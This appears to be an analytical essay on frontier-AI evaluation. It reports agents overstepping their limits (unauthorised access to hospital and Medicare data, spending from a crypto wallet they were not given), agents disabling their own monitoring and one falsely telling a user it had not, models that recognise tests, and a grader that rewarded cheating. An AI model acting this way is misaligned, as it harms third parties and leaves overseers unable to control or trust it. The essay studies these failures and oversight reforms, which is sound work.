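Language models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity.

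This measure is attractive because it doesn't depend on an imagined attacker. A limit based on general ability could slow a company down before anyone had identified the specific danger, which a list of named risks can't do. The measure is also continuous, so it doesn't run out of hard questions as a fixed test does.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought the limit would push companies towards more *reinforcement learning*, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. A company close to the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and use rewards to make it a better agent, and the model's perplexity might barely change.

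Kaplan's objection is strong because companies adapt to whatever a test measures, as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did. Perplexity could still be one measure among several, because companies would find it harder to game a combination that also included tests of agents at work.

### Models that recognise a test

A well-designed test can still mislead if a model behaves differently when it appears to recognise that it is being tested. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly learn when someone is evaluating them. Evaluators then have to work out how such a model would behave outside the test.

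More testing doesn't solve this. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those (invented numbers again). Evaluators will see misbehaviour in 0.4% of tests, a fifth of the true rate. Running a hundred times as many tests will make their estimate more precise, but it will still be about 0.4%.

Short tests can also miss behaviour that, as CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out, appears only over long tasks or repeated interactions. The paper adds that future models may learn to leave things out of their *chain of thought*, the written reasoning that researchers read to understand what a model is doing.

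One response is to look outside the tests. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to search real conversations for user responses that suggest a model has done something wrong. This can reveal failures that no test designer imagined, but only after users have encountered them. The safety frameworks also make some allowance for models that recognize tests, through Google DeepMind's threshold for stealthy models and OpenAI's rule on sandbagging.

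### Nineteen published incidents

In the summer of 2026, unexpected results also began turning up outside the test environment. One case, which did little damage, led OpenAI to publish such results systematically. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the next day, 5 September, that it had not disclosed the episode.

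The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks. It adds that the European Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't clearly fit either category. But outsiders had already made the finding public, and OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour 11 days after acknowledging the incident. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company also began introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues.

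The framework is voluntary. According to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". In one of the first six reports, a model in training left notes telling itself not to be subservient to humans. In another, agents turned an internal software store into a message board.

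By 16 October OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, writes that the earliest happened in January and most in May or June, and that OpenAI typically learned of them or disclosed them months later. In one that OpenAI rated critical, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission. In another, a model paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet its testers had not given it.

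The hospital case also exposed a fault in OpenAI's grading. A second model graded the first one's research, but it did not consistently penalise the unauthorised access and marked some of the answers correct. A score that counts only correct answers measures persistence and rule-breaking as well as skill. During training, a good grade makes a model more likely to repeat what it did, so a grader that misses cheating can train the model to cheat. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspects that this contributed to the Hugging Face break-in.

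OpenAI responded to these and other incidents by tightening security, improving its grading, and, during training and evaluation, blocking models from the live internet and monitoring all their traffic for misaligned behaviour. In late September it also paused training of its latest models, the second pause in three months. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the announcement came hours after OpenAI said it was reviewing several incidents involving federal websites. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The changes OpenAI listed do not include a new capability threshold.

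The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, credits OpenAI with pausing internal use of a model while it built new safeguards, and with explaining the problem in detail. But he complains that people now expect models to be misaligned and respond only when this interferes with a planned deployment. The fixes partly support his complaint. Blocking and monitoring contain an agent without changing what it is inclined to do, much as repairing the valve at Davis-Besse did not change the operators' training. Better grading, however, addresses a possible cause of the misalignment.

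Nineteen is also a poor guide to how often agents misbehave, because a single report can cover many occurrences. The one about self-directed notes covers 27. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) says OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity by 26 September. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Many of those may be trivial or duplicates, but the companies decide which ones the public hears about.

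### The Medicare portal

An Australian case has a much fuller record, because a senator asked for the government's emails and texts and a minister tabled almost 100 pages of them in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the delay. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent lacked the safeguards of public models. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or other personal information.

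| Stage | Length |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it (19 June to 12 August) | at most 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the agency (12 August to 10 September) | at least 29 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office learning of the breach | 9 days |

OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of past runs. It then took about a month to write to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, and sent the email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Nobody at the agency read it for almost 36 hours. Cybersecurity staff confirmed the flaw on the fifth day, and other bodies, including the country's AI Safety Institute, heard only after nine days. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable" and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it, according to Fortune's *'Expressed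 my disappointment'* (2026).

In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not publish the review's findings. One recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines. Ministers appear to intend more than that. Stanciuc's *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026) reports that Australia will create an AI safety regulator and require companies to report hacks, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) mentions "significant penalties". The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027.

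A reporting deadline would have shortened the second stage in the table but not the first, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. OpenAI's wider monitoring may therefore matter more than the new law. The government was responsible for the nine days in Canberra. A small exercise that began with an email to the public inbox would probably have exposed that weakness in an afternoon.

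### Two agents that weakened their monitoring

On 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which its AI agents weakened safeguards. On 3 October an agent repairing software switched off automatic alerts to the security team, treating an earlier instruction not to send messages as a reason to do so. Three days later OpenAI discovered that another agent had removed the monitoring from a program it was moving and then told the user that it had not. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, and took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

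OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. Admitting that was better than accepting a convenient explanation, as NASA's engineers did for the damaged O-rings. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen several cases besides these two of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

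OpenAI published them about two weeks after they happened, whereas it took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. OpenAI is making monitoring harder to disable and developing tests of whether models tend to evade it. If OpenAI makes a release depend on those tests, it will have changed its rules as well as its controls in response to the finding.

The table sets out what each finding changed, where "none reported" refers to public accounts up to early December 2026.

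| Finding | Threshold | Test or monitoring | Training or release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that recognise tests | Google DeepMind has a related one | OpenAI also searches real use | none reported |
| Wiki incident | none reported | new framework for disclosure | none reported |
| Other agent incidents | none reported | better grading, wider monitoring | no live internet in training or tests; September pause |
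| Medicare breach | none reported | no separate change reported | none reported |
| Weakened monitoring | none reported | new tests in development | none reported |

OpenAI probably made some of these changes in response to several incidents at once, so the rows overlap.

### What would show that a developer had dismissed a finding

A company that wanted to ignore a finding would be unlikely to publish it, and OpenAI has published several that embarrassed it. But published findings don't show what happens to those that remain private. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that no independent institution would have discovered the summer's hacking incidents if the companies had kept quiet. Anthropic learned that its models had broken into three outside companies only when it reviewed its records months later.

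Freedman runs an organisation that promotes independent verification, the remedy the article recommends. The article also appeared a month before outsiders exposed the wiki incident without OpenAI's help. They could do this because the agents had written on a public website, whereas a warning that stays inside a company leaves no public trace.

The most useful record would be an internal log of every unexpected finding, published or not. Each entry would give the date, who received the finding, what they decided and why, and which threshold, test or release decision it affected. An estimate of how close the event came to serious harm, like those American nuclear regulators make for near misses, would help more than a severity label such as "critical".

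A finding in the log would count as dismissed if it contradicted an assumption behind a test or release, and someone with authority over that test or release received it, closed the matter without answering the evidence, and went ahead on the old assumption. A reason that concerned only the launch date would not answer the evidence. Putting other work first would not count as dismissal if the decision was written down and its cost estimated.

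The Reuters report about the wiki comes closest to such evidence, but it shows only that leaders knew for some weeks and said nothing publicly. They may have been investigating. In TEPCO's case, the emails and testimony that settled these questions came out in court years later. Embedded evaluators could ask for a random sample of closed, unpublished reports now, while the people who closed them are still there to explain why.
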